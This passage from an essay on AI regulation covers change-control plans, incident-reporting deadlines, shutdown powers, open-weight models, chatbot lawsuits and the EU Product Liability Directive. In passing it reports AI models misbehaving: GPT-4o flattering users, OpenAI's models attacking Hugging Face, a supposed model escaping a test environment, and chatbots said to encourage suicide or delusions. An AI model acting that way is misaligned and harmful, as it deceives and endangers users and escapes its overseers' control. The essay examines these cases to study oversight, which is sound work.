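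The FDA lets a maker of medical software submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results each change must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

An AI developer could do something similar with a fixed set of behavioural tests. An update that stayed within the agreed limits could go out immediately, but one that exceeded them, or gave the model a new ability or tool, would need approval again. Returning to an approved version should never need permission. Some changes wouldn't show up in the tests, so the developer would still have to release updates gradually and listen to its testers.

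### Reporting an incident

Other people may need to know about a failure even after the developer has dealt with it. Three sets of rules set deadlines:

| Rules | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
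| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with deadlines from the Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, including a death or serious harm to someone's health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The GPT-4o episode ended within five days, so a report filed by California's ordinary deadline could have arrived after the faulty version was gone. The episode probably wouldn't have required a report anyway, because California's definition of a reportable incident focuses on catastrophic risks and certain failures of control. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may fall outside that definition if nobody was hurt.

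The EU's definition is wider and can include a single death to which a model contributed, whatever the person was using it for. But the developer first has to learn of the death, and a hospital that treats a child for an overdose has no duty to ask which app his mother consulted. Medicines regulators partly address this problem by also collecting reports from doctors and patients. A similar public channel for AI would bring in many unreliable reports, but it might reveal a pattern that no developer could see alone.

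A 72-hour reporting deadline is most useful when other companies face the same danger. If a model has escaped a test environment, other developers would want to know before they run their own tests. If the problem is that a model flatters users, a detailed account after a week, like OpenAI's, is probably more useful than a hurried form after three days.

### Ordering a shutdown

OpenAI withdrew the update voluntarily. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that refuses. It can also talk to the developer first and make the developer's promises binding.

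In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day for having no such switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the act covers.

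Both powers can be used without a list of the model's uses, but they are meant for severe dangers. The Commission could act under Article 93 against an assistant that gives bad advice about medicines only if it considered the harm serious enough to be a systemic risk, or if the developer had broken one of its other duties. That advice would be even harder to classify as catastrophic under the American bill.

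A complete shutdown also hurts people who depend on the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Those users had lost only a familiar style of conversation, whereas a hospital that had built its medication checker on the model would lose more. For many failures, it would be better to order the developer to return to an earlier version or switch off one ability. These options are available only if the developer has kept the earlier version ready and can separate the ability from the rest of the model.

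### Downloaded weights

A model cannot be fully withdrawn once people have downloaded its weights. The developer can delete its own copy, websites can stop hosting the file and cloud companies can stop renting the model out. But a copy on somebody's own computer runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot shut it down remotely.

Suppose 50,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99% of them delete the file when the developer asks. The other 500 still have a working model, and any of them can share it with the rest again. Those who ignore the request are likely to include the people who worry the regulator most. An order under Article 93 could stop further official distribution and so protect law-abiding businesses from relying on a faulty model, but it would do little to stop thieves.

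For open weights, an approver therefore has to learn as much as possible before the weights are published. A developer could first offer the model only through its own app and API for, say, three months, and publish the weights if nothing serious emerges. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copy, and it would miss some dangers, since people can remove safeguards from weights in ways they can't through an API. But it would expose a fault like GPT-4o's flattery while the developer could still correct it.

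### Lawsuits over chatbots

A regulator usually acts when it sees a pattern of injuries, but a court can deal with a single one, even if nobody had listed the use beforehand. The court decides whether the company should have made its product safer for that use.

The leading American case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and that the strict rules on defective products did not apply because the app was a service.

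In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which matters for developers whose models reach the public through other companies' apps.

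The court decided whether Garcia could pursue her claims, not whether the app was defective. No jury will decide that question in her case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several others. The distinction between design and ideas therefore remains largely untested. It will often be hard to apply, because if a model encourages a despairing teenager, the encouragement consists of words, but the developer's training made those words more likely.

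Foreseeable use is central to *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, discouraged him from seeking help and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that he had misused the product in unauthorised and unforeseeable ways. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

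American product law generally requires makers to account for misuse they can foresee, so a ban in the terms of service is a weak defence if the company knows that people ignore it. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the use was unforeseeable. It has a better argument on causation, because the parents must show that a safer design would probably have made a difference.

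A developer that monitors conversations creates evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to monitor. But product liability also covers what a company ought to have foreseen, so a developer can't avoid liability by not looking, as American Express partly did.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, over suicides and severe delusions. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his belief that she was conspiring against him. Adams was not the user, so no suitability check on ChatGPT's customers would have considered whether the product was safe for her.

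Courts have decided some smaller cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him, but the journalist who read it had seen warnings about errors and soon established that it was false. Disclaimers can therefore help a developer in court, even though they may do little to change how people use a chatbot.

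### The EU's new product liability law

EU legislation has settled part of what American courts are still working out. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

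Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court has to consider, among other things, how the maker presents the product and its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances. A developer whose documents all exclude use in recruitment may avoid the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but no contract term can remove its liability to an injured person under the directive.

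Suppose the mother's assistant recommends twice the safe dose of paracetamol and her son suffers liver damage. She can argue that the use was foreseeable, since studies of real conversations show how often people ask about health. If the technical evidence is too complex for her to prove that the assistant was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the court can presume either one once she shows that it is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

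Its strongest reply may be that the harm came from information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for printing health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An assistant differs from a newspaper because its software writes a new answer for each person and could have asked the child's weight first. I expect courts to accept that distinction in at least some cases, but the directive doesn't clearly establish it.

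Updates can also make it unclear which law applies. A model released before 9 December 2026 stays under the old law, which did not clearly cover software. If the developer later modifies it substantially, the new directive treats the result as newly placed on the market. A lawyer might therefore have to establish whether a January update was substantial before knowing which law covers an injury in February.

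The directive also makes the developer liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update, while it controls the product. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product can become liable as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the product's defects, including any that came with the software.

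The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost by following bad advice about a fund. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of an attack on its records, though a patient injured as a result might be able to claim. The patient would have to show that the model was less safe than she was entitled to expect, and the developer could argue that the thief caused the harm.

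Liability works best when the injured person can identify the product, show what it did and sue a company that can pay. If someone used a model to shut down many hospitals, the damages might exceed everything the developer owns. A million people who each lose €10 through a model's bad advice will rarely go to court. If the weights came from an anonymous website, injured people may have nobody to sue.
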